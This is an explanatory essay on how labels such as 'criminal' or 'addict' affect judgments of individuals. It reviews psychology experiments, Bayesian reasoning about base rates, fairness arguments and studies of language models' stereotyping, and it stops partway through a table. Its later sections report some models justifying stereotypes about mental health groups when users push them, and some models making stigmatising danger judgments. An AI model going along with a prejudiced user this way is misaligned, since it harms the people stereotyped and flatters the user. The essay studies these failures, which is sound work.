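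Thagard and Kunda argue that the mild response to the insult stopped readers from seeing the construction worker as aggressive but not as working class, and people associate punching and cursing with the working class. Readers may instead have rated each man against others in his trade, so that "unaggressive" meant unaggressive for a construction worker. Either way, the occupational label made no difference to the trait ratings but did affect the predictions, although the conduct was the same. An experiment that collects only trait ratings can therefore miss an effect that would appear in predictions.

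Thagard and Kunda also report that a computer version of their model reproduced most of the main findings about stereotypes and individuating information. That shows the model is workable, but it isn't a very demanding test. The model's links represent what people already believe about which characteristics go together, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can fit many different patterns. The model also covers only fairly automatic impressions, not the deliberate effort an unprejudiced person might make to correct a first impression.

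### An ambiguous performance

The best-known evidence that a category can distort how people interpret conduct comes from Darley and Gross (1983), *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*. They asked Princeton undergraduates to judge the ability of Hannah, a nine-year-old. Some saw film of her in a run-down urban neighbourhood and learned that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a wealthy suburb and learned that her parents were an attorney and a writer. Half of each group rated her immediately. The other half first watched the same film of her answering 25 test questions, in which she got some hard ones right and some easy ones wrong.

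Students who rated Hannah immediately placed her close to her actual school grade. Her background made a significant difference in only one of three subject areas. Among students who had watched the test, those who believed she was well off gave her higher grade levels in all three. They also remembered a different performance:

| | Well-off background | Poor background |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions she got right | 94% | 79% |
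| Moderate questions she got right | 69% | 53% |
| Difficult questions she got right | 37% | 36% |
| School grade the test was suited to | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Darley and Gross concluded that people treat a weak category as a hypothesis. They hesitate to judge a child by her parents' jobs, but then look for confirmation in what she does and feel they have been objective. The students' own opinions fit this account, since on average they rated social class as slightly less than useful for predicting ability. But the students who saw only the neighbourhood may have had the same beliefs and kept quiet about them. Darley and Gross made the answers anonymous to try to prevent this, but accepted that people might still hold back when they know they are being studied. The pattern also didn't hold for every judgment, since Hannah's background affected ratings of her motivation, sociability and maturity whether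 or not students had seen the test.

Darley and Gross's result has not held up well. Henderson (2015) quotes an article by Claire Lehmann, which reports that two attempts at an exact replication found the opposite pattern, with people applying the class stereotype when they knew nothing else about the girl and dropping it when they did. Darley and Gross had only 15 students in each of the four main groups, so chance could have strongly affected their result. Sagar and Schofield's study of pushes is still evidence that a category can affect how people interpret an ambiguous act. The more surprising idea, that watching someone's conduct makes people stereotype more, now has more evidence against it than for it.

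### When a bad label improves the rating

A category can also shift judgment in an unexpected direction. Bettencourt and colleagues (2015) combined 1,153 effects from 201 studies to examine when people judge the same information differently because of the person's group. They tested three theories that each predict some people will get more extreme ratings than others for the same conduct.

According to expectancy-violation theory, conduct has more impact when it contradicts the stereotype. In a 1987 experiment by Jussim, Coleman and Lerch, white participants rated Black job applicants who seemed skilled above otherwise identical white applicants, and white applicants who seemed unskilled below otherwise identical Black ones. According to complexity-extremity theory, people have simpler ideas about groups they don't belong to, so each new fact about an outsider shifts their opinion more,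 in either direction. The third theory, which came from research on the "black sheep" effect, makes nearly the opposite prediction, that people are hardest on members of their own group who let it down. Belgian students, for example, rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans.

Bettencourt and colleagues found considerable support for all three theories, each within limits. This makes it hard to predict even whether a label will raise or lower a person's rating. If expectancy violation dominates, an ex-convict who returns a wallet could score higher than a teacher who does the same, because readers expected less of him. If the label makes readers suspect his motives, he will score lower. The label's average effect across readers could be close to zero even though it changed many individual judgments.

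### Ratings and reaction times

The evidence so far comes mostly from explicit measures, in which people say what they think of someone. Psychologists also use indirect measures, which infer an association from how quickly people respond. The most common is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. Participants sort names and words into categories with two keys. In one part of the test, the pairings on the keys match a stereotype, and in another part they contradict it. The score is

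D = (average time for contradicting pairs − average time for matching pairs) / standard deviation of the person's times

Someone who takes 900 milliseconds for contradicting pairs and 800 for matching ones, with a standard deviation of 250, has a D of 0.4. A positive score suggests that the person associates the individuals in the test with their groups' stereotypes.

On the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures reaction times, facts often weaken a stereotype without overturning it. Rubinstein and Jussim averaged 14 studies in which participants learned facts that contradicted the stereotypes about two people, for example that the one from the group with the worse reputation was the more able. The average stereotype effect on the IAT was 0.71 standard deviations without these facts and 0.08, close to neutral, with them. In the same studies, participants' explicit ratings followed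 the facts, and the effect reversed to between −0.63 and −2.39.

General liking seems harder to shift than a particular stereotype. In experiments by McConnell and colleagues, people's indirect evaluations of a heavier, Black or unattractive person stayed negative whether they read about that person's good or bad behaviour. In 23 studies, Navon and colleagues tested reactions to pairs of celebrities, about whom people already know a great deal. They chose pairs in which participants said they preferred the member of the stigmatised group (21 studies) or liked both equally (two studies). In 13 of the 23, participants' reaction times still favoured the celebrity outside the stigmatised group.

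The visibility of the category matters. Navon and colleagues used Black celebrities whom participants preferred to white ones. The IAT detected no preference for either group when it showed only names, but it detected a preference for the white celebrities when it showed photographs. Participants presumably knew the celebrities' race in both cases, so the photographs seem to have made race more salient without adding new information.

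These results may not reveal a hidden judgment. Reaction times are noisy and may be harder to change than ratings. People giving explicit ratings may also be trying to give the obviously correct answer. Rubinstein and Jussim consider these explanations but think they probably can't account for differences this large. Explicit ratings are the better benchmark for a language model's scores, because both are answers to a stated question.

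### Groups that people seem to have chosen

People tend to judge others more harshly for a stigma they see as controllable. Many people see crime and addiction as choices, so a good deed might improve the reputation of a criminal or an addict less than that of someone who was born into their group. Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in six experiments in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*.

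In one experiment, 205 people read about a heavier man and a thinner man. Some read that each man's weight was due to his diet, some read that it was due to biology, and the rest got no explanation. Half the participants also learned that the heavier man was highly motivated and the thinner one lazy. Two experiments on religion compared a Muslim with a Buddhist. To make membership seem chosen, the researchers said that the man had converted. To make it seem unchosen, they said, for example, that he wanted to leave his religion but his family had threatened to disown him. The facts that contradicted the stereotype portrayed the Muslim as the more peaceful of the two.

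In all three experiments, the facts changed both ratings and reaction times, and the size of these changes didn't depend significantly on whether membership seemed to be a choice. In the online experiment on religion, the facts moved the average D score by 0.56 when membership was a choice and by 0.42 when it wasn't, a small difference in the opposite direction to the prediction. In the student version, the changes were 0.38 and 0.42 respectively.

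The other three experiments used invented groups, such as the competent Niffians, and are much less informative. In one, participants didn't absorb the facts about the individuals. In another, the facts didn't change reaction times, and in the last, reaction times shifted slightly in the wrong direction. Many participants also failed memory checks on what they had read. If the facts have no effect on reaction times, an experiment can't show whether controllability weakens that effect.

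The results are also a weak guide to how people judge someone labelled a "criminal" or an "addict". Converting to a religion is almost no evidence of whether someone is peaceful, but choosing to rob a shop is some evidence about their honesty, which may be the trait being judged. That choice is itself conduct, so a reader could reasonably give it weight without any prejudice against the group. To test the idea on criminals, an experimenter would have to vary how freely a person committed the same offence and see whether later good conduct improved the ratings by the same amount.

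### Clear, ambiguous and irrelevant conduct

*Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, says that stereotypes often influence judgment when facts about the individual are missing or ambiguous, but have little or no influence when the facts are clear and relevant. The second claim is well supported for explicit ratings, provided that the person's conduct bears on the exact question. For example, the construction worker's clear restraint settled whether he was aggressive, but not whether he would curse.

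It is less certain that people rely more on a category when the conduct is ambiguous. Rubinstein and Jussim describe an experiment in which participants saw no college application, an incomplete one or a full one. Racial bias on the IAT fell steadily as the applications became more informative. But another study varied how informative the facts were and found no such pattern. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* also found that making the information about a person less diagnostic did not increase the influence of the person's gender. Together with the failed replications of the Hannah experiment, these results suggest that people sometimes rely more on a category when conduct is ambiguous, but not always.

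Conduct irrelevant to the question often weakens the effect of the category, even though it should make no difference. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. In a 1981 study by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, people expected an engineering student to tolerate stronger electric shocks than a music student. The gap shrank when they learned something uninformative about the student, such as that he was Catholic.

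Some irrelevant details about a person dilute stereotypes more than others. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, distinguish clearly irrelevant information, such as the fact that a student bought a notebook before class, from "pseudorelevant" information, which would be useful for many judgments but not for the one at hand. For example, how someone gets on with their parents is little help in judging how health-conscious they are, but it sounds like a fact about their character. In three earlier studies, Hilton and Fein had found that pseudorelevant details consistently diluted stereotypes, while clearly irrelevant ones had very little effect.

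One study tested whether pseudorelevant details, which seem relevant to a judgment but aren't, make a person seem less typical of a group, so that beliefs about the group no longer seem to apply. Democrats and Republicans learned about a political candidate and said whether they would vote for him. Pseudorelevant details weakened the link between participants' attitudes to the party and their voting intentions more than clearly irrelevant details did. They also made the candidate seem less representative of his party, and the two effects were correlated.

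Typicality can matter even with a label as damning as "murderer". Fein and Hilton cite research by Ellsworth and colleagues in which supporters of the death penalty were reluctant to recommend it for a mass murderer who didn't match their image of one.

Dilution helps people with a damaging label and hurts people with a flattering one, whether or not the label was good evidence, so it is not the same as fairness. It can also interfere with experiments. A researcher who gives Daniel a close relationship with his mother to make the vignette more realistic may reduce the label effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

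## When a label is evidence, and when it is counted twice

Judging whether a reader gave a label too much weight requires some idea of how much it deserved. The standard way to work this out is Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

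odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

### One, two and three returned wallets

Suppose that 20% of people are keepers, who usually keep a lost wallet, and that the share is 40% among people with some label, such as "ex-convict". Keepers return one lost wallet in five, and everyone else returns four in five. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio for a returned wallet is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, so each return divides the odds that someone is a keeper by four.

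For a man without the label, the odds start at 0.25 and fall after one return to 0.0625, a probability of 5.9%. For a man with the label, they start at 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 and fall to 0.167, a probability of 14.3%.

| Wallets returned | Without the label | With the label | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| One | 5.9% | 14.3% | 8.4 |
| Two | 1.5% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
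| Three | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.6 |

In every row, the label multiplies the odds by the same factor, 0.667 / 0.25 = 2.67. When the odds are already small, this barely changes the probability. Even one returned wallet makes the labelled man a lower risk than an unlabelled stranger (14.3% against 20%).

Forced choices, like those in Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment, can make a label look more important than ratings would. If a model must choose between two men who have each returned three wallets and differ only in that one has a label, the unlabelled man is the better choice every time, although the difference is only 0.6 points.

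In this example, conduct should outweigh the label. A kept wallet multiplies the odds by four, so an unlabelled man who kept one has a 50% chance of being a keeper, compared with 14.3% for a labelled man who returned one. But if the file recorded no conduct except that each man says good morning to his neighbours, the label should count for more, because keepers are probably about as polite as anyone else. So a judge can be right to let a label outweigh conduct.

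The calculation also assumes that the three returns are independent once we know whether the man is a keeper. If he returned all three in the week before a parole hearing, one motive could explain them all, so the second and third would add little evidence.

A label can legitimately change what an act shows. Suppose ex-convicts expect the police to suspect them first, so keepers among them return half the wallets they find. The likelihood ratio of a return is then 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and one return lowers the labelled man's probability of being a keeper only from 40% to 29%. This version of the interpretive effect is defensible, but it depends on a fact about how ex-convicts behave, not just a vague feeling that the man probably wanted a reward.

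### Counting one theft twice

So far, the label has been separate evidence, but in many files the writer calls Daniel a criminal because of the theft conviction that the file also describes. Suppose this conviction raises the probability that he is a keeper from 20% to 40%. A reader who raises the odds once for the conviction and again for the label gets odds of 0.667 × 2.67 = 1.78, or a probability of 64%. If Daniel then returns a wallet, this reader's estimate falls to 31%, when it should be 14%.

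To avoid counting the label twice, the reader has to ask what it adds to the facts already in the file. If the file records a theft conviction, the likelihood ratio for "criminal" should compare how often writers use the word for keepers with a theft conviction and for other people with one. If they use it equally often for both, the ratio is 1 and the label should not change the reader's estimate.

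A label sometimes adds information. If the file contains only a neighbour's accusation, "convicted thief" adds that a court considered the evidence and found Daniel guilty. If the file already mentions the verdict, the label adds nothing about it. A probation officer who has read Daniel's whole record and calls him a "criminal" may also know of offences that the file doesn't mention. The residual label effect should therefore be zero only when the description is complete, or when the reader has no reason to think that the writer knew more.

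People make a closely related mistake, which Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) call base rate intrusion. Their participants read about a charity that decides whom to invite to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses, and doctors are more likely to be invited. Gender predicts who gets invited only because more doctors are men, so it should make no difference once someone's job is known. But participants rated a male doctor's chances at 6.18 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a female doctor's at 4.36. For nurses, the ratings were 3.70 for a man and 5.58 for a woman.

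The gaps nearly disappeared (5.76 against 5.51 for doctors, 4.46 against 4.61 for nurses) when the researchers made three changes together. They removed the statement that the charity would invite more men, removed the reminder that doctors tend to be men, and made it clearer which individuals they were asking about. Making only one or two of these changes reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Some of the original error may have come from participants assuming that everything in the instructions was relevant.

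Participants made a similar mistake about spoons. They thought a factory that decides which spoons to keep solely by whether they are intact was less likely to keep an intact plastic spoon than an intact metal one. So a reader could count Daniel's theft twice without having anything against people with convictions.

### Criminal, addict and refugee

The label "criminal" adds the most information when a file is vague, where it may be the only sign that there was an offence. But it doesn't show how many offences there were or how recently they happened, and a reader who fills these gaps with an image of a typical criminal is guessing.

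"Addict" usually gives less information than the facts it replaces. "Dependent on alcohol for the past four years" names the substance and implies that the problem is current, while "addict" does neither reliably. If a description includes both, "addict" should have almost no further effect on the model's judgment of the person.

The reason an addiction matters to a judgment may also not apply to the person being judged. Suppose addiction makes people more likely to steal only because they need money for drugs. If a file shows that a woman with an addiction has a good salary and gets her medication free from a clinic, her addiction should no longer affect the estimate of how likely she is to steal, just as gender should no longer affect the charity's estimate once it knows who is a doctor. In reality, addiction may affect behaviour in other ways, so the label might still deserve some weight.

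Whether the label "refugee" is evidence depends on the question. Refugee status has no obvious bearing on honesty, so its likelihood ratio for keeping a wallet should be about 1. But the label can be informative about whether a man's account of persecution is true. If the file contains only his own account, "refugee" may add that officials examined and accepted it, which resembles a court's finding except that it counts in his favour. If the file already records that he received asylum in March, the label adds nothing.

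### Should anyone judge a person by a group's rate?

Everything up to this point takes for granted that a judge may use a group's base rate if the arithmetic is right. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Someone who judges a person should want the most accurate estimate the evidence allows.
2. How common a property is in a group is evidence about a member of the group, at least when little else is known about that member.
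3. Ignoring evidence makes estimates less accurate on average.

The judge should therefore use the base rate. People object to different parts of this argument, and some objections are much better than others.

One objection to using a group's rate is that everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Suppose 60% of recently released ex-convicts are keepers, but only 10% of those with old convictions are. If six in ten of the ex-convicts are recent releases, the average is 40%. That is too low for the recent releases and too high for the others, such as a man whose only conviction dates from 2015. The usual reply is to use the most specific group that has a reliable rate. This seems right, and it favours using conduct, because what someone has done often puts him in a narrower group. But very narrow groups contain too few people for a reliable rate, so broader groups can still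 be useful.

Official crime rates depend on who gets caught. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two towns steal, but the police catch half the thieves in one town and a quarter in the other. Then 5% of the first town and 2.5% of the second will have convictions, and the first will look twice as dishonest. A defender of base rates can accept this, because premise 2 concerns the true rate, not the police figures. But this reply may not help much in practice, since nobody knows exactly how many thieves the police missed.

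The harder case is an accurate rate that results from injustice. The philosopher Rima Basu discusses one in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*. Barack Obama once told an interviewer that every black professional man his age has had someone hand him their car keys while he waited for his own car outside a restaurant. Basu imagines a restaurant where, because of past discrimination, the vast majority of valets are black. A guest who mistakes Obama for a valet there has racially profiled him, but reasoned from a real pattern. Basu argues that unjust social structures shape the patterns people see, and that these patterns reinforce racist and sexist beliefs.

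The guest's reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the guest confuses the share of valets who are black with the share of black men outside the restaurant who are valets. If all five valets and ten of the hundred guests are black men, a black man at the door has only a one in three chance of being a valet. It is easy to make the same mistake with role labels. Even if most burglars had earlier convictions, it wouldn't follow that most people with convictions are burglars.

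But correcting the arithmetic doesn't answer Basu's point, since the correct rate could still be high and result from discrimination. One reply is that injustice is a reason to change who gets which job, but not to misjudge how likely something is. That reply does little to help the man holding someone else's keys, because the discrimination harms him again each time a stranger judges him by a rate that results from it.

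Many people think a person has a right to be judged on his own conduct rather than on what others like him do. The law sometimes reflects this view. Cao and Banaji (2016) note in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* that American courts have rejected the use of base rates to determine guilt and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on gender. Some hiring laws also require employers to assess applicants individually.

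The best reply is that evidence about an individual is statistical too. Returning a wallet is evidence that Daniel is honest only because honest people generally return wallets more often than dishonest people. If it is unfair to judge him by what other ex-convicts do, why is it fair to judge him by what other people who return wallets do? The most promising answer is that Daniel chose to return the wallet, but he has no control over how other ex-convicts behave.

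On this view, some role labels are less fair to use than others. Daniel is called a "criminal" partly because of something he chose to do, so he has less reason to complain about being judged by that label than a woman has to complain about being judged by a rate for women. People become refugees mostly because of what others did, so a refugee's complaint is about as strong as the woman's. But even for "criminal", the 40% comes from the behaviour of other people with convictions, so Daniel's choice doesn't make using the label entirely fair.

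Some philosophers argue that we need more evidence to believe something bad about a person when being wrong would be morally worse. They call this moral encroachment. Critics reply that moral stakes should affect what we do, but not what we think is probable.

Decision theory shows how far the critics' answer can go. Someone who must decide whether to trust Daniel with a wallet can make two mistakes: refusing an honest man or trusting a keeper. To minimise the expected cost, they should refuse when

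odds that he is a keeper > cost of wrongly refusing / cost of wrongly trusting

After one returned wallet, the odds that trust is misplaced are 1/16 without the label and 1/6 with it. The label changes the decision only if a wrongful refusal is between 1/16 and 1/6 as bad as misplaced trust. After three returns, that range falls to between 1/256 and 1/96. If wrongly refusing someone is at all serious, the label soon stops changing the decision, though it still affects the estimated odds.

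Defenders of moral encroachment can answer that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. This matters most for flat statements such as "he is dishonest". In the wallet example, though, drawing that conclusion from a 40% risk would be a mistake for a model whichever side is right, because 40% isn't enough to justify the belief by any reasonable standard.

### People who use the rate and condemn it

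People themselves are inconsistent. In their first experiment, Cao and Banaji told 574 people that Jonathan and Elizabeth were a doctor and a nurse, without saying which was which. Most participants said the two were equally likely to be the doctor, but on the Implicit Association Test, most of the same participants associated Jonathan with "doctor" (an average D of −0.43, where negative scores favour Jonathan).

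The researchers then told some of them that Elizabeth was the doctor. These participants' stated beliefs moved almost all the way to the correct answer, reaching 2.64 on a scale where 3 meant that Elizabeth was definitely the doctor, but the average D moved only to −0.20, which still favoured Jonathan. Two similar experiments, one of them with the invented names Lapper and Affina, had the same result. In a fourth, both people were men, so there was no gender stereotype to overcome, and the reaction times matched the facts.

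As with the earlier results from this test, these reaction times may not reflect what participants believed. But people also use gender when they state probabilities openly, as Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) found in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*. Participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated the chance that each was the doctor. They then learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery, and estimated again. Those told that the man had operated gave him an 86% chance of being the doctor, while those told that the woman had operated gave her 78%.

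The gap is consistent with Bayes' rule because some nurses do perform surgery, such as removing skin cancers. The likelihood ratio is therefore large but finite, so the fact that more doctors are men still affects the probability that the person is a doctor. If only doctors operated, the ratio would be infinite and gender should make no difference.

In a separate study, 199 people considered a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then rated Person X's statement that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On average, they gave it 2.28 out of 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, below the neutral score of 4. In another study, participants could give Person X up to 30 cents. They gave an average of 4 cents when Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 10 cents when Person X said the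 two were equally likely.

The same people can do both. Cao and colleagues had 348 participants estimate the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. The average estimate was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. Later in the session, participants rated Person X's statement about the surgeons at 3.29 on average. Even those who gave it the lowest possible rating had favoured the man in their own pilot estimates.

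Cao and colleagues point out that this may not be hypocrisy, because participants may have thought a sexist was more likely than a statistician to say what Person X said. Their low opinion of Person X would then also be an inference from a base rate, about the kind of people who make such remarks. Ratings also depended on the type of job, and were close to neutral, between about 3.5 and 3.8, when Person X said the same about a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker.

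### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same questions

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave these tasks to two models and compared the answers with the original human data. They collected 420 responses from each model for the hospital question and 840 from each for the combined test, in which the model estimated probabilities about a pilot, answered some unrelated trivia and then rated Person X. The table gives averages.

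| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man is the doctor, before anyone operates | 70% | 72% | 64% |
| Man who operated is the doctor | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Woman who operated is the doctor | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Man who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Woman who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Rating of Person X (1 to 7) | 3.29 | 2.15 | 1.01 |

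Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the doctor. Once they were told who had operated, gender made almost no difference, because they treated performing surgery as proof that someone was the doctor. Claude estimated in every response that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which would make whoever operated certain to be the doctor. GPT-4o gave the same estimate in 99% of responses, as did 35% of people.

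In the combined test, both models always answered that a man and a woman who had each performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They then judged Person X more harshly than people did. Claude gave the statement the lowest possible rating for both fairness and justice in all 840 responses.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used gender themselves when estimating who was the pilot. The charge seems too strong for the surgery question. If no nurses operate, "equally likely" is the correct answer and Person X is wrong, so a consistent judge would give Person X a low rating for accuracy. The models were wrong to assume that no nurses operate, but their verdict follows from that assumption.

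GPT-4o's answers to the pilot question are inconsistent in a different way. In all 420 responses about a woman, it estimated that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control. If so, a woman who has done so must be the pilot, and her gender should make no difference. Yet GPT-4o put the chance that she was the pilot at 92% on average, six points lower than for a man. This looks like base rate intrusion, although in half the responses GPT-4o estimated that chance before estimating how many flight attendants speak to air traffic control.

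The best evidence of hypocrisy comes from a smaller pilot study of other jobs, with 210 responses per job from each model. A man and a woman had each put out a fire, and in 61% of its responses Claude agreed that the man was more likely to be a firefighter. It then gave Person X, who had said the same thing, an average rating of 2.39, with almost every rating below neutral. The rating combines accuracy and fairness, so Claude may have marked the claim down as unfair rather than inaccurate, but it had just made the same claim itself.

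Condemnation affected Claude's decisions as well as its ratings. In a version with imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing in every response when he favoured the man, and 15 cents in every response when he said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases, despite its low ratings.

The models' estimates depended heavily on the order of the questions. In the hospital task, Claude's median estimate that the man was the doctor was 50% if that question came first, but 71% if Claude had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. In the pilot task, the same change of order raised GPT-4o's median estimate that the man was the pilot from 80% to 95%. It also raised both models' median estimates for the person who had spoken to air traffic control from 95% to 100%. People's estimates also changed with the order in the hospital task, but by less, and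 they did not change significantly in the pilot task.

Ratings of Person X were steadier. GPT-4o's median rating was 2.25 when Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor and 2.00 when he said the woman was less likely to be one, which amounts to the same claim. Claude's ratings were so close to the minimum that wording could hardly affect them.

Both models are old (the versions date from August 2024 and February 2025), and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments also concern gender, which isn't a role label, and the models had to infer a person's role rather than judge the person by it. The results still show that a decisive act can almost completely override a group difference in a model's judgment, and that how a model judges people who use base rates is a poor predictor of whether it uses them itself.

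### When models ignore the rate they are given

Models can also give too little weight to a base rate, as Locksley, Hepburn and Ortiz thought people did when they set aside a sex stereotype. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) told six models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors in computer science and the humanities. The number of computer scientists was 75 in one version and 25 in the other. The models read a description of one professor, Jason, and estimated the chance that he was a computer scientist.

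The prior odds are 3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second. The description is the same in both, so the final odds should differ by a factor of nine, however informative the description is. When the description suggested neither field, four of the six models came very close to that factor. When it fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, the factor was between 1.2 and 2.6 for all six.

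GPT-4o, for example, gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when 75 of the professors were, and a 74% chance when only 25 were. If the first figure is right, the second should be about 28%. People did only slightly better in similar experiments, where the odds they gave changed by a factor of about 2 instead of the correct factor of about 5.4.

The models seem to have judged Jason by how closely his description matched a stereotype of a computer scientist, and they nearly ignored the numbers for his group. That shouldn't reassure anyone worried about labels, because a model could make the same mistake with Daniel. It might ignore an accurate statement that few people with one old conviction steal again, and call him a risk because he left school early and has moved house a lot, which fits a stereotype of a criminal.

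The error was easy to correct in this test. Asking the models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it could be enough to make them apply Bayes' rule step by step. Correcting it was much harder when Li and Rui left out the base rates, so the models had to supply their own. The models read a description of a graduate student called Adam, which resembled a student of agricultural and veterinary science, and judged which subject he was studying. When asked separately, GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in that field. When it worked through the calculation for Adam, after several increasingly explicit prompts, it used figures between 10% and 30% for the same share.

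These models are also from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But most files about real people don't include base rates, so a model has to estimate them itself to give "criminal" or "addict" the proper weight. If its estimate changes with the description it has just read, it will give the label the wrong weight even if its arithmetic is perfect.

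## Judgments of character, intention and dangerousness

Experiments on how models judge a stranger's character or dangerousness usually supply either a label or a description of the person's behaviour, but not both. *SocialStigmaQA*, an early large test of labels, was published by IBM researchers in 2023. It combines a list of 93 conditions and identities stigmatised in the United States with 37 templates, which are short stories that end in a question, such as whether to recommend someone for an internship. The list includes gang membership, HIV and being Asian American, so only some of the entries are role labels. With several styles of prompt, the test has about 10,000 questions.

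The ideal answer is "can't tell", because the stories give no good reason for a yes or a no. The models of the time gave the biased answer to between 45% and 59% of the questions. The test also includes stories with no stigma in them, which help show how much of that score is due to the label. In an invented example, a model might call 40% of patients with severe abdominal pain drug seekers when the story has no label, and 50% when it has one. The label would account for only 10 percentage points, and the other 40 would reflect a general suspicion of patients in pain.

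A test like this can show that a label changes the model's answer when the story gives almost no other information about the person. It can't show that a label has a larger effect than conduct, because the people in the stories do nothing that could count for or against them. It also can't isolate a residual label effect, because "gang member" is the only sign in the story that the person belongs to a gang. The drug-seeker question comes close to showing the interpretive effect, since the label changes what a visit to the emergency room seems to show about the patient's intentions.

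The scoring also misses some label effects, because a model could answer "can't tell" about two people even if it puts the risk at 5% for one and 45% for the other. And it doesn't distinguish labels that provide some evidence about the question from labels that provide none, although gang membership is more relevant to violence than HIV is to being a good intern.

*SDARE-Bench* (2026) points out that fixed questions about attitudes reveal less about newer models because safety training now suppresses openly harmful answers. It tested eight models on conversations instead, and found failures that involved no openly harmful text.

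Some models still endorse stereotypes when a user pushes them. In *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, Dutta, Magu and colleagues asked open-weight models to justify stereotypes about people with mental health conditions. Several widely used models did so, at rates that varied by model and condition. Because a request to justify a claim invites agreement, the result is better evidence of how readily a model goes along with a prejudiced user than of how it would judge a person when asked neutrally.

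### Behaviour without the diagnosis

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* tests how models respond to descriptions of symptoms rather than to psychiatric labels. Moore and colleagues took their vignettes, none of which names a condition, from a national survey of Americans' attitudes to mental illness. In the vignette for alcohol dependence, a man needs twice as much alcohol as he used to for the same effect, becomes sweaty and agitated when he tries to stop, and makes plans with his family and then cancels them. In the one for schizophrenia, a man believes that people are spying on him, stays in his room and hears voices that tell him what to do. A third vignette describes depression, and a control describes someone with ordinary worries who sometimes argues with his family.

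Five models answered 14 questions about each of 72 versions of a person's description, which varied gender, race and education. Six of the questions measured stigma. Five of these asked how willing the model would be to work closely with the person, be friends, socialise, live next door or have the person marry into the family, and the sixth asked how likely the person was to be violent towards others. To give the models every chance to do well, the researchers began with an instruction that cast them as expert therapists and told them not to stigmatise clients.

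GPT-4o still gave the stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. No model gave a stigmatising answer about the person with ordinary worries. All five models always answered against having the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. However, Llama 2 70B put only 198 of its 1,008 answers in the required format, so its results are weak evidence.

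These differences come from described behaviour and symptoms, because nothing else distinguishes the vignettes. The experiment covers a single row of the wallet table, since the vignettes have no label and only the conduct changes. It shows that conduct can change a model's answers substantially, but comparing that effect with the effect of labels would require measuring both on the same models and questions. *SocialStigmaQA* can't supply the label measurement because it used different models and questions.

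Some of the answers that counted as stigma may also be reasonable. When a man can't stop drinking and keeps cancelling plans, his conduct gives a colleague some reason to hesitate. The answers about violence are harder to defend. The schizophrenia vignette describes no threat or attack, yet Llama 3.1 405B almost always answered that the person was likely to do something violent to others.

The model may have recognised schizophrenia and applied a stereotype of schizophrenics, or it may have reasoned from the voices that tell the man what to do. Adding "he is a schizophrenic" to half of the vignettes would measure how much the label adds to the description's effect and help to separate these explanations. If the model had already classed him as schizophrenic, the label should change little.

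Moore and colleagues report that 1,171 Americans who answered the survey in 2018 showed similar amounts of stigma in all four cases, though slightly less towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression and ordinary worries. GPT-4o showed less stigma than people did towards depression and about as much towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. If people really are as reluctant to befriend someone with ordinary worries as someone who hears voices, the questions may partly measure how wary people are of strangers in general.

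### What models write before they answer

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, had eight models write out their reasoning before answering, because a multiple-choice answer alone doesn't show how a model got from the behaviour to its judgment. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, reused the four vignettes and added four more, for bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. Like the original four, the new vignettes describe the person without naming the condition.

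Two clinical psychologists drew eight categories of stigma from earlier research, and six of them appeared in the models' reasoning. The clinicians rated severity from 1 (none) to 5 (overt), and the table shows some of the most severe examples.

| Category | Example from a model's reasoning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Danger or threat | Working with a man who hears voices would be unsafe | 5 |
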